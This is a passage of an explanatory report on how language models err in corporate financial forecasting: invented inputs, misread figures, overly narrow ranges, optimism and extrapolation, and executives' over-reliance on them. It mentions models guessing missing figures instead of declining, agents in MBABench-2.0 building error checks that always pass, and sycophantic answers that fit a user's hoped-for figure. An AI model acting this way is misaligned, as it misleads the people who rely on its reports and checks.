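The model could have replied that the loss rate was missing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offers a two-part explanation of why models often don't do this, with one part for each stage of training.

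In the first stage, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training text. Some facts follow patterns and some don't. Spelling follows rules that a model can learn from many examples, but nothing about a stranger's name reveals their birthday. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model's error rate when it generates statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when it sorts statements into valid and invalid:

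generation error rate ≳ 2 × sorting error rate

A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also produce false ones. For facts without a pattern, its error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A private company's loss rate does not appear in the training text at all, so the model can't have learned it.

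The second stage is meant to correct such errors, and the researchers blame test scoring for those that remain. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average than declining whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a 30% chance, a guess averages 0.3 points. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With *t* at 75%, the deduction is 3 points and the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so the model scores better by declining.

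In the later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions and told the models how the answers would be scored. When errors lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. The researchers also tried a simple remedy, having the model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the instructions stated the scoring, the remedy improved the score at every penalty, including zero.

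This explains well why guessing persists, but not how much of the problem comes from scoring rather than other parts of training. Developers also choose their own training rewards, so outside tests can't be the whole cause. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer.

Current models still guess a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* scores models on factual questions from 42 topics, adding for right answers, subtracting for wrong ones and leaving the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 67% correctly and scores 43. If the score is the share right minus the share wrong, it gets about 24% wrong and declines or partly answers about 9%. It therefore gives a wrong answer to roughly seven in ten of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The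 lowest such rate on the list is 1%, from a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, so models can decline. These questions test general knowledge, and a model may behave differently when working from a company's workbook.

*RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how a model handles an empty cell in a workbook. The researchers took exam-style finance questions and removed a premise that the answer depended on. In one example, they deleted the size of a fall in a bond's yield and asked GPT-5.1-mini how far the yield would fall. The model chose 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point) and reported a confidence of 85.

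In a harder version, the researchers replaced the listed correct option with "none of the above". Five general-purpose models chose it an average of 65.5% of the time in English and 39.6% in Chinese. A model can also decline to choose a number without noticing what is missing. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B chose "none of the above" for 89.1% of the English questions, but its explanation identified the missing premise for only 20.7%. The highest score on this measure among the eight open models was 42.5%.

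The results from the version without "none of the above" are less useful. Several models scored higher in English after the premise was removed, and Dai and colleagues suspect that some guesses happened to match the answer key. The models are also older and smaller than the best ones now available. Still, *K-FinHallu* (2026), a Korean test, found a similar weakness in frontier models, which were competent at spotting wrong answers about financial documents but struggled to judge whether the documents could answer the question at all.

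An analyst without a loss rate, like a model, would often have to assume one because the forecast can't run without it. Either one should label the rate as an assumption and ask someone who might have the real figure.

### Error rates when the data are there

Misread or mistyped figures are easier to measure than invented ones, because the right answer is in the document. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on the 2024 annual reports of 453 S&P 500 companies. Each model had to restore a number hidden in a sentence from the section where managers discuss results, using the report's tables and the sentences on either side. The main test has 2,406 hidden numbers. An answer counted as right if both the value and the unit matched after rounding.

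Claude Sonnet 4 was right 95.6% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. Many freely downloadable models did far worse, including Llama-3.3-70B at 37.0%. Many of Llama's errors were in scale, such as giving "$150" for $150 million, and correcting these would have raised its accuracy to 57.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same problem to a lesser degree, getting the value right in 97.8% of cases and the unit in 93.1%.

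Even a 4.4% error rate matters when a forecast has several inputs. If a model had a 4.4% chance of misreading each of the subscription company's five inputs, about one forecast in five would contain at least one misread figure. The real rate is probably lower, because a tidy five-row table should be easier to read than an annual report.

Sensible-looking arithmetic can produce a wrong answer. In one question, models had to work out what an investment fund paid for 90% of a venture that then bought a shopping center for $62.1m. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of $62.1m and answered $55.9m. But the venture had borrowed part of the price. A table elsewhere in the report gave one investor's 18.1% share of the mortgage as $7.2m, so the whole mortgage was about $39.7m. The owners paid the remaining $22.4m, and the fund's 90% share of that was $20.2m. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly.

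Zhang and colleagues stress that even the best models failed on 10–20% of the most complex calculations. That category has only ten questions in the main test, so the figure reflects one or two wrong answers. The test may also overstate how well the leading models perform. The researchers used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide which numbers a reader could work out from the report, and kept only the numbers on which all three agreed. This removed the most ambiguous cases and every case where the data were missing.

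*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested whether repeating a question exposes errors. Three small open models (8 to 9 billion parameters) answered about 6,100 questions that required a calculation from a company filing. Wang then asked them every question they got wrong, and a sample of those they got right, eight more times. When all eight answers to a question agreed, they were wrong 15–23% of the time.

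Wang sorted the unanimous wrong answers by cause:

- In 38–53%, depending on the model, the right numbers were in the working but the result was wrong, because of a slip or the wrong operation.
- In 27–38%, the model had left out a number it needed, for example by reading a different line or year.
- In 11–12%, the size was right and the sign was wrong, so an increase became a decrease.

Scale errors made up 3–4%, but the true share is higher because the grading accepted answers that were off by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

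Wang also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it produces an answer. The classifier scored 0.70–0.77 at separating right from wrong among the unanimous answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of the simple alternatives, such as asking the model whether its answer was true, scored 0.55–0.62. A team that could review only a fifth of Qwen3-8B's answers would find 45% of the errors using the classifier, 37% by asking the model, and 20% by picking at random. The classifier is useful, but most errors would still go unreviewed. It also requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't get with ChatGPT or Claude, and a classifier trained on one set of questions worked poorly on another.

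Current models do much better at arithmetic and now make other kinds of mistakes. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen et al., 2026) tested more than 20 agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 101 tasks that involved building a financial spreadsheet from scratch. Some of these were corporate planning models. The best agent got every answer in the workbook right 59% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty or above, and 45% of the time on the hardest tasks. Only 16% of the top agent's workbooks were both accurate and good enough for another person to check and reuse.

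The researchers examined every workbook with a wrong answer. Misread instructions caused 44% of the failures and poor professional judgment caused 28%. For example, some agents paid a full monthly salary twice a month because the staff were paid every two weeks. Mistakes in building the calculation caused 11%. Among the 12 strongest agents, misread instructions and poor judgment caused 85% of failures. In one task, seven agents reported a balance of $933.6m when the question asked for the year's movement, which was $26.4m.

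### What documents, code and citations fix

Companies usually try to prevent these errors by supplying the model with source documents (often called retrieval), having it calculate with code or spreadsheet formulas, and requiring a citation for each number. Judging from the tests above, the effects are roughly these:

| Fault | Source documents | Calculation by code | Required citations |
|---|---|---|---|
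| Invented input | Fewer, if the documents contain the figure | No effect | Easier to spot |
| Misread number | Little effect | No effect | Easier to spot |
| Arithmetic slip | No effect | Very few left | No effect |
| Invented benchmark | Fewer, if the documents contain a real one | No effect | Easier to spot |
| Citation without the number | Fewer | No effect | Possibly more |

Retrieval helps most when the missing number is somewhere in the documents. Kalai and colleagues point out that when it isn't, the usual way of scoring models still rewards a guess. Retrieval also can't prevent misreading, since the models in *FAITH* were given the right tables and still made mistakes. More documents may make misreading more likely, because a folder with five versions of last year's budget can contain five different loss rates.

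Code makes the arithmetic reliable but, as in the earlier examples, doesn't check the inputs or the choice of operation. It can also make a bad number look more credible. In *MBABench-2.0*, agents often built error checks from their own figures. One agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always lies in that range, so a reviewer would have seen a row of passed checks whether or not the forecasts were sound.

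Requiring a language model to cite a source for each figure gives reviewers somewhere to look, which is an improvement on "the industry average". But a model that guesses loss rates when it has none may also guess sources. A better rule is to require the exact sentence or cell that contains the figure and have an ordinary program confirm that the figure is there. Someone still has to read the source, because the program can't tell whether a 6% loss rate in a survey refers to customers or revenue, or whether the companies surveyed are comparable.

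Instructing models not to invent figures helps a little. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a test of 24 agents that build company forecasts, restricts them to a single workbook and tells them not to invent figures they can't derive from it. A finance team can easily give the same instruction. It would work better with an explicit alternative, such as writing MISSING in the cell, because the *Nature* experiment found that models declined more often when told that declining earned credit. However, a model has to detect a gap before it can report it, and the *RealFin* results suggest that models often fail to do so.

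Some companies also have a second model check the first one's answers against the documents. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested such a checker on 4,086 examples based on US company filings, to which they had added nine kinds of error. The checker missed between 5.3% and 46.8% of the errors, depending on the kind, and caught small changes more reliably than answers that were far from the truth. A redesigned checker classified 95.6% of the examples correctly, but its instructions had it compare each answer with the correct one, which nobody reviewing a forecast has.

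### Public cases

The best-documented cases involve fabricated references. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of a fee of about A$440,000 for a government report on the system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited publications that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model.

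A month later, the Canadian news site *The Independent* reported that a health staffing plan, for which Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte almost C$1.6m, also cited research papers that do not exist. Deloitte stood by the plan's recommendations and said it had used AI only for a small number of citations. In September 2026, *False info, real problems* (Gaetano, 2026), an article for accountants, still described hallucinations as an unsolved problem at even the largest accounting firms.

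No well-documented public case involves a company's revenue forecast or budget. The Canadian staffing plan comes closest because it includes projections, but the reported problems were in its references, not in those projections.

The scarcity of publicly known cases in corporate budgets is weak evidence that fabricated figures are rare there. Governments publish the reports they commission, so anyone can look up a reference and find that it doesn't exist, but budgets stay inside the company. When revenue comes in $4.8m below plan, managers have many explanations to choose from and are unlikely to think first of an invented loss rate from ten months earlier. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports a survey by the software vendor Macabacus in which 62% of finance professionals believed that an AI error had reached a client or internal decision-maker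 in the past year. Many of them thought nobody had noticed.

### How often people get spreadsheets wrong

Finance teams made many errors before they had language models. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, who collected audits of working spreadsheets over many years, found that around nine in ten contained at least one error. Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson of Dartmouth College audited 50 spreadsheets used by organizations and reported in 2009 that between 0.8% and 1.8% of formula cells were wrong, depending on what counts as an error.

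If 1% of formulas are wrong, a workbook with 200 formulas has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Some of these errors are expensive. Poeltl and colleagues write that when Barclays bought parts of Lehman Brothers in 2008, an unclear spreadsheet led it to buy 179 assets by mistake.

The 1–2% rate for people and the 4.4% rate for the best model in *FAITH* measure different things. The human rate is per formula, in spreadsheets that people had time to correct. The *FAITH* rate is per question, on a single attempt, and the questions require finding a figure among 19 tables on average. *MBABench-2.0* has no human baseline. Nobody seems to have compared the errors of finance staff and current models on the same forecasting task, which is what a finance chief would want to know.

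Powell and colleagues traced the effects of errors in 25 spreadsheets and found that many errors changed no results, while others affected only unimportant parts of the sheet. An invented customer loss rate will probably do more harm, because every later year's customers, revenue and profit depend on it.

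## False precision in generated forecasts

A forecast can use the right records and the right arithmetic and still mislead, because nobody knows next year's loss rate in advance. False precision means stating a forecast more exactly, or with a narrower range, than the evidence allows. A language model might produce any of these for the subscription company:

- "$126.37m", which has too many digits
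- "$126m", which has no range
- "$124m to $128m, with 90% confidence", which has a range that is too narrow

Extra digits are the easiest form of false precision to spot. The last digit of $126.37m stands for $10,000, which is less than one customer pays in a year, so the figure implies that the company knows next year's customer count almost exactly. A model can produce this figure with correct arithmetic, since a loss rate of 9.69% leaves 10,531 customers, who pay $126.37m. The board needs only the rounded figure, but the exact one should stay in the workbook so that a reviewer can retrace the calculation.

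A forecast of "$126m" looks more modest than a more precise figure, but the reader still can't tell whether $120m would be an ordinary disappointment or nearly impossible. Models sometimes add a range without prompting. In an example from *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of numerical forecasting, GPT-5.1 put Montreal's population in 2027 at about 4.76 million, with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. It gave no probability for the range, so a reader can't tell how likely the population is to fall outside it.

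### How wide the range should be

The subscription company can work out a reasonable range from its drivers. Suppose its records suggest the following standard deviations, which measure how far each driver typically lands from its forecast:

| Driver | Forecast | Standard deviation | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss rate | 10% | 2 percentage points (200 customers) | $2.40m |
| New customers | 1,500 | 300 | $3.60m |
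| Price | $12,000 | 3% ($360) | $3.78m |

If the drivers vary independently, a bad year for one will often coincide with a good year for another. The combined standard deviation is therefore smaller than the sum of the three effects:

√(2.40² + 3.60² + 3.78²) ≈ $5.7m

For a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the forecast, which here is roughly $116.5m to $135.5m. The standard deviation is more than 500 times $0.01m, the smallest increment shown in "$126.37m", so the forecast is not accurate enough to justify the last digit. The model's range of $124m to $128m would contain the actual revenue only about 27% of the time, though it is presented as a 90% interval.

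The range matters even more for profit. With costs fixed at $114.0m, operating profit could be from $2.5m to $21.5m, and the company's borrowing limit from $7.5m to $64.5m. A board that sees only "$12.0m of profit" can't tell how wide these ranges are.

Independence is a strong assumption. In a recession, more customers leave, fewer join and the sales team offers discounts, all at once. On the other hand, a price increase that brings in more from each customer may also drive some customers away. Correlation measures how closely two things move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (in lockstep). Applied to the three revenue effects, it changes the range a good deal:

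| How the drivers move | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $5.7m | $116.5m to $135.5m |
| Partly together (correlations of 0.5) | $8.0m | $112.8m to $139.2m |
| In lockstep | $9.8m | $109.9m to $142.1m |
| Price against customer numbers (−0.5), the rest independent | $3.2m | $120.7m to $131.3m |

A company with only a few years of records can't estimate these correlations well. Showing the board both the independent case and the recession case is probably more honest than choosing one. All four ranges also assume that the revenue formula is right.

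### How to score a range

The simplest test of a forecaster's ranges is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. For *N* forecasts, each with a lower bound *l*, an upper bound *u* and an outcome *y*:

coverage = (number of forecasts with *l* ≤ *y* ≤ *u*) ÷ *N*

Calibrated 90% intervals have a coverage of about 90%. Coverage alone is easy to game, because a forecaster who always says "between zero and $1bn" will score 100%. The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, also penalizes width:

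score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which *y* falls outside the range)

Here α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the range. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so each $1m by which revenue falls outside the range adds 20 to the score. Lower scores are better. If the company's revenue turns out to be $123.6m, the model's range of $124m to $128m scores 4 + 20 × 0.4 = 12, which is better than the 19 scored by the wider range of $116.5m to $135.5m. If revenue is $120.0m, the narrow range scores 4 + 20 × 4 = 84 and the wide one still scores 19.

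An overconfident forecast can score better in a single year. Over many years, if revenue varies as the independent case assumes, the narrow range would have an average score of about 61 and the wide one about 24, where lower is better. A forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the range it believes.

### How often models' ranges contain the outcome

In *QuantSightBench*, the broadest recent measurement, Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions with numerical answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter concerned business, finance and technology. The models could search roughly 320,000 news articles from before that period.

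None of the models reached 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. Even the best model's 90% ranges were therefore wrong about twice as often as they should have been. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so the leading models of late 2026 may come closer to 90%.

Several of the detailed results bear on budgets:

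- When the prompt did not specify a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. Anyone who asks for "a range" should say what probability it is meant to have.
- Coverage fell as the numbers grew. Most models exceeded 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, and most were below 65% when it was above 100,000. Working in millions of dollars might help, although large quantities may simply be harder to predict.
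- The models did widen their ranges on questions where their estimates were further off, but not by enough.
- More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65.4% to 72.6%, and made little difference to GPT-5.1.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test of smaller models on estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time on average. Asking for more certainty hardly changed the result. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time, and its 99% intervals did so 64% of the time. A board member who asks such a model for a "worst case" may get little more than its ordinary range.

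*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 500 randomly chosen combinations of a stock and a month from 1926 to 2023. The researchers gave the model the previous ten years of monthly returns and asked for the next month's return with an 80% interval. It gave 485 usable answers, and its intervals contained the actual return 69.3% of the time.

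Intervals from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the same ten years of data, which any spreadsheet can calculate, did better than GPT-4o's and contained the return 78.0% of the time. GPT-4o's intervals were narrower, averaging 21.1 percentage points against 24.8, and most of the returns outside them were above the upper bound. GPT-4o is an old model, but the comparison suggests that a company with a long history of data on a driver should calculate the range from that data before asking a model for one.

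Tests designed for financial ranges are at an early stage. *FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) has models give 80% intervals for share prices later the same day, but its published pilot covers one trading day and 33 forecasts. None of these studies tests ranges for a company's own revenue.

Training may explain some of the overconfidence. Kong and colleagues argue that the usual methods reward confident, specific answers over admissions of uncertainty, which also encourages models to guess missing figures.

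### Asking, repeating and simulating

To find out how uncertain a generated forecast is, a finance team can ask the model how sure it is, run the prompt several times, or simulate the result from the drivers. These methods measure different things.

Asking a model how confident it is in a forecast produces a statement such as "I am 90% confident". This statement is also generated text, and only a comparison with past outcomes can show whether forecasts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

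Repeating the prompt shows how much the answer varies from run to run. Suppose the team runs the same prompt ten times and gets $126.0m nine times and $126.4m once. The answers are stable because nearly every run used a 10% loss rate, and they would be just as stable if the actual rate turned out to be 14%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models*, a survey by Zhao, Sun and Xu (2026), notes that repeated answers can agree because they share an error. Wang's tests on company filings, described earlier, showed the same thing.

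In their study of simulated finance chiefs, Graham and colleagues ran each prompt three times. GPT-5.4's answers were very consistent, with about 96% of the variation coming from differences between prompts rather than between runs, but they explained only 27% of the variation in what the real executives said.

The term "coverage" can hide whether a model's intervals were tested against real outcomes or only against its own answers. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activations and predicts how widely its repeated answers will spread. The probe's 90% intervals had a coverage of 90.5–90.9%, which is the share of the model's own answers that fell inside them. This figure does not measure how often the intervals contained the real outcome.

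**Simulating from the drivers** estimates how uncertainty in the inputs carries through to revenue:

1. A program draws a loss rate, a number of new customers and a price at random from their distributions.
2. It calculates the revenue they produce.
3. It repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range that leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results.

For the subscription company, a simulation gives almost the same range as the formula above, and it also works for forecasts that are too complicated for a formula. The range depends on the standard deviations used, so if a language model supplies them and makes each one half as large as it should be, the range shrinks to about $121.3m to $130.7m, and 10,000 simulated results will make it look well supported. A simulation also leaves out anything that isn't among its drivers, such as a new competitor.

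### Optimism and extrapolation

A forecast's range can also be centered on the wrong value. People tend to expect good outcomes and to assume that recent trends will continue, and language models may pick up these biases because they learn from text that people wrote.

In the stock-return study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o's forecasts for the next month averaged 2.0%, compared with 1.38% in the data it received and an actual average return of 1.12%. The gap between forecast and outcome was not statistically significant in this sample, but it was highly significant in an earlier run with 10,000 prompts. Fewer than 1% of the forecasts were negative. GPT-4o's forecasts of the average monthly return over the next ten years averaged 4.11%, which would compound to about 62% a year.

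The direction of the bias depends on the model. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models from eight providers on 60 pairs of opposite scenarios in ten languages. Fourteen leaned optimistic, and the other two, Anthropic's frontier models, leaned pessimistic. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant seems to set the direction, since it reduced the bias in Alibaba's Qwen models and made Meta's Llama models more optimistic. A company that changes its AI supplier between two budgets could therefore see its forecast move for reasons unrelated to the business.

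Models asked to imitate executives are sometimes less optimistic than the executives themselves. In the study by Graham and colleagues, GPT-5.4 rated the economy at 56.6 out of 100 on average when playing the finance chiefs, while the real finance chiefs rated it at 60.1.

The evidence on extrapolation is more consistent. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank ten stocks by expected return in each of 1,283 weekly contests, using the previous 12 weeks of returns. It gave the most weight to the latest weeks, and more than the contests' human entrants did. Since stock returns tend to reverse over such short periods, the model's rankings slightly favored stocks that went on to do worse. The pattern was very similar when the researchers relabeled the same numbers as quarterly changes in cash flow, which is much closer to a finance team's work.

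Whether a trend will continue depends on how persistent the series is, meaning how much of an unusual value carries over to the next period. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) describes a test of how well a model judges persistence. The model forecasts later values of a random series with known persistence, and the researchers calculate the persistence its forecasts imply. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated market returns, varying the persistence from strongly positive to strongly negative. GPT-4o put almost the same weight on the latest return every time, even when a good month made a bad one more likely.

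The subscription company's loss rate fell from 12% to 10%. A model that extends the trend will forecast a loss rate of 8% and revenue of $128.4m. If the rate instead returns to its two-year average of 11%, revenue will be $124.8m. Two years of data can't show which is more likely, so someone who knows why the rate fell should choose between the two assumptions.

Better prompts only partly reduce extrapolation. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step or to avoid human biases had little effect. The most effective prompt, which included a summary of research on how investors extrapolate, reduced the weight on the latest month by about 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated in much the same way. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found the same tendency in forecasts for S&P 500 stocks and proposes further training as a remedy, but few finance teams could do that themselves.

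### Finance chiefs' own ranges

Overconfident ranges were common in finance long before language models. From June 2001 to March 2011, the quarterly Duke University survey described earlier also asked finance executives to predict the S&P 500's return over the next year. They gave a forecast and an 80% interval, with a 1-in-10 chance that the actual return would fall below the interval and a 1-in-10 chance that it would rise above it. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analyzed more than 13,300 of these forecasts and found that the intervals contained the actual return only 36.3% of the time.

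Everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same number, so one market crash could make hundreds of forecasts wrong at once. The width of the forecast ranges is better evidence of false precision. The ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past annual returns spanned 42.2 points. Even in the calmest quarters, only 59% of outcomes fell inside them.

The same finance chiefs who were overconfident about the stock market, which it isn't their job to predict, were also overconfident about their own companies' projects. Companies with more overconfident finance chiefs tended to invest more and carry more debt, but the researchers could not establish that overconfidence was the cause.

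Experience did very little to improve executives' forecast ranges. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed the survey to 2018 and found that actual returns fell within the executives' ranges 31.5% of the time over the whole period and 24.0% of the time in the years after the first study. Predicted and actual returns both averaged about 5.0% a year, but the ranges were too narrow. After a miss, executives widened their next range by about 2 points, although it needed to be roughly three times as wide. By their ninth miss, they no longer widened it.

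GPT-4o's 80% intervals contained the actual return 69.3% of the time, compared with 36.3% for the executives' intervals. However, the model had ten years of returns and was predicting a single stock one month ahead, while the executives were predicting the whole market a year ahead, usually without a table of past returns. Chen and colleagues cite research by Hartzmark and Sussman in which people did better when they saw historical data, although their ranges hardly changed with the level of confidence requested. GPT-4o's ranges did widen at higher confidence levels, but remained too narrow. A model with data probably gives better ranges than an executive without it, but nobody has compared the two on a company's revenue.

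### Recalibrating the ranges

If a forecaster's ranges are too narrow by a consistent amount, someone can measure the error and correct it. The best-established method is conformal prediction, which needs a set of earlier forecasts with known outcomes. Epstein and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. For each earlier forecast, calculate how far the outcome fell outside the range: *s* = the larger of (*l* − *y*) and (*y* − *u*). The result is negative if the outcome was inside.
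2. Sort the *n* results from smallest to largest.
3. Take the result in position (1 − α) × (*n* + 1), rounded up, and call it *q*.
4. Extend each new range by *q* at both ends, so that it runs from *l* − *q* to *u* + *q*.

Suppose the subscription company has 19 earlier forecasts and wants 90% intervals. Since 0.9 × 20 = 18, *q* is the 18th-smallest result, which is the second largest. If *q* is $6m, the model's range of $124m to $128m widens by $6m at each end, to $118m to $134m. If the earlier ranges were too wide, *q* is negative and the new range is narrower.

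In the estimation puzzles, widening the ranges brought coverage very close to the stated level for every model. The average interval score improved by 25% for 90% intervals and by 59% for 99% intervals, so the better coverage more than made up for the extra width.

The guarantee holds only if the earlier cases and the new one are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same conditions and their order doesn't matter. Budgets often don't meet this condition, although puzzles easily do. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, notes that economic data have short histories and sudden breaks. Zhao and colleagues warn that a range calibrated under one set of market conditions may fail under another.

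A company may also have too few past forecasts. A 90% interval needs at least nine, and with exactly nine, *q* is the largest error among them. For annual budgets, that means nine years of records. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which applied the method to models that grade text, found that coverage became higher and steadier as the set of past cases grew. A company could collect cases faster from monthly or regional forecasts, but a dollar correction calculated from those would not fit the annual total.

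Other methods need fewer past outcomes, or none:

- **Reading the model's probabilities.** A program can build a range from the answers to which the model gives the highest probabilities. This raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage at the 90% level from 63% to 85%, but made its interval score worse because the ranges became too wide. It also requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.
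- **Temperature scaling.** A program flattens those probabilities by a single factor, so that unlikely answers get more weight. Some known outcomes are still necessary to choose the factor.
- **Pooling repeated ranges.** The team asks for a 90% interval many times, then takes the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the right range if each answer reflects a random slice of what the model has inferred. That assumption is their hypothesis about why models are overconfident. If every run assumes a 10% loss rate, the pooled range will still be too narrow.

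Conformal prediction can recalibrate any forecaster's ranges, so a fair comparison would apply it to both the model's and the finance chief's. The model's main advantage is that it can produce hundreds of test forecasts for past periods in an afternoon. An executive who knows how those periods turned out can't produce valid test forecasts for them, and neither can a model that has memorized the results.

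For forecasts that a company makes often and under similar conditions, such as monthly renewals in each region, a recalibrated model would probably give better ranges than the finance chiefs in the Duke survey did. The case for using it to forecast annual revenue is much weaker, because there are few past outcomes to learn from. Calculating that range from the drivers, using standard deviations from the company's own records, is likely to be more useful. Recalibration also won't remove optimism, because conformal prediction widens the range equally on both sides and doesn't move the middle.

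## How executives rely on machine forecasts

A forecast with an invented loss rate or a range that is too narrow does little harm until somebody acts on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect contrary evidence or one's own checks, can make this more likely. Suppose the subscription company's finance chief receives the earlier forecast of $128.4m, which is based on an assumed loss rate of 8%, and also has the latest billing report, which shows 10%. Sending the forecast to the board without checking it against the report would be an example of automation bias.

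Researchers can't observe people's states of mind, so they mostly measure reliance, which is what people do with advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice from an AI system and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Automation bias is only one cause of over-reliance, and the other causes need different remedies.

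### Anchoring, agreeable models and reasonable trust

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. Suppose an analyst corrects the loss rate to 10%, which lowers the forecast to $126.0m, but the finance chief settles on $127.5m because the original forecast was $128.4m. Anchoring also happens without machine forecasts. *AI-Powered Forecasting* (Jain, 2026) gives the example of a sales head who forecasts that 28% of potential deals will close because the annual plan says so, when the average over the past year is 22%. If the subscription company's figure of 1,500 new customers contained the same error, the realistic number would be about 1,180, and revenue would be $122.2m.

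A model can also give the answer its user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. Even a careful reader may miss this fault in the output, because the answer looks like independent support. The easiest check is to ask again in a new conversation without mentioning the hoped-for result.

It is reasonable to rely on a tool when there is evidence that it is accurate. If a program's forecasts of monthly renewals have missed by 2% on average over the past two years, and the sales manager's have missed by 5%, the company should normally use the program's, and one bad month doesn't make that a mistake. Automation bias is reliance that doesn't depend on such evidence. A single wrong forecast therefore can't show whether the person who relied on it had good reason to trust the program or was showing automation bias.

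### From the question to the boardroom

The wording of a request can bias a forecast. A finance chief who asks "What will revenue be next year?" leaves the model to choose its assumptions, but one who asks "The board is hoping for $132m, is that realistic?" gives it a target, which it can reach by assuming 2,000 new customers instead of 1,500. The answer is then anchored to the figure the finance chief supplied. Automation bias can also affect the forecast if the finance chief doesn't bother to supply the company's loss rate, assuming the model already has information about the industry.

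A finance chief who hasn't made an estimate has nothing to compare the model's forecast with, so they anchor on it. The text around the figure also matters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, warns that readers can mistake fluent writing for accuracy or expertise. A fluent explanation of why customer losses should settle at 8% may discourage a reader from opening the billing report.

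When the figure reaches the board, directors see "$128.4m" and the finance chief's name, so they rely on that person and may not know that a model was involved. They may assume that the finance team checked the figure, while the finance team expects the directors to question anything odd, whatever the formal review duties are. Once the board approves the budget, $128.4m becomes the anchor for later forecasts, and a correction to $126.0m will look like bad news about the business.

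Nobody seems to have run an experiment that follows one forecast through all of these steps. Most studies cover the middle step, in which a person reads the machine's answer and decides what to do with it.

### The Nvidia experiment

The best-known study of executives is an experiment on stock forecasts. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, had about 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, describes the procedure:

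1. Everyone looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead.
2. The researchers divided the participants at random. One group discussed the stock with peers in small groups. The other consulted ChatGPT and had instructions not to talk to anyone.
3. Everyone submitted a revised forecast.
4. A month later, the researchers compared both sets of forecasts with the actual price.

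The two groups began with similar expectations and then moved in opposite directions:

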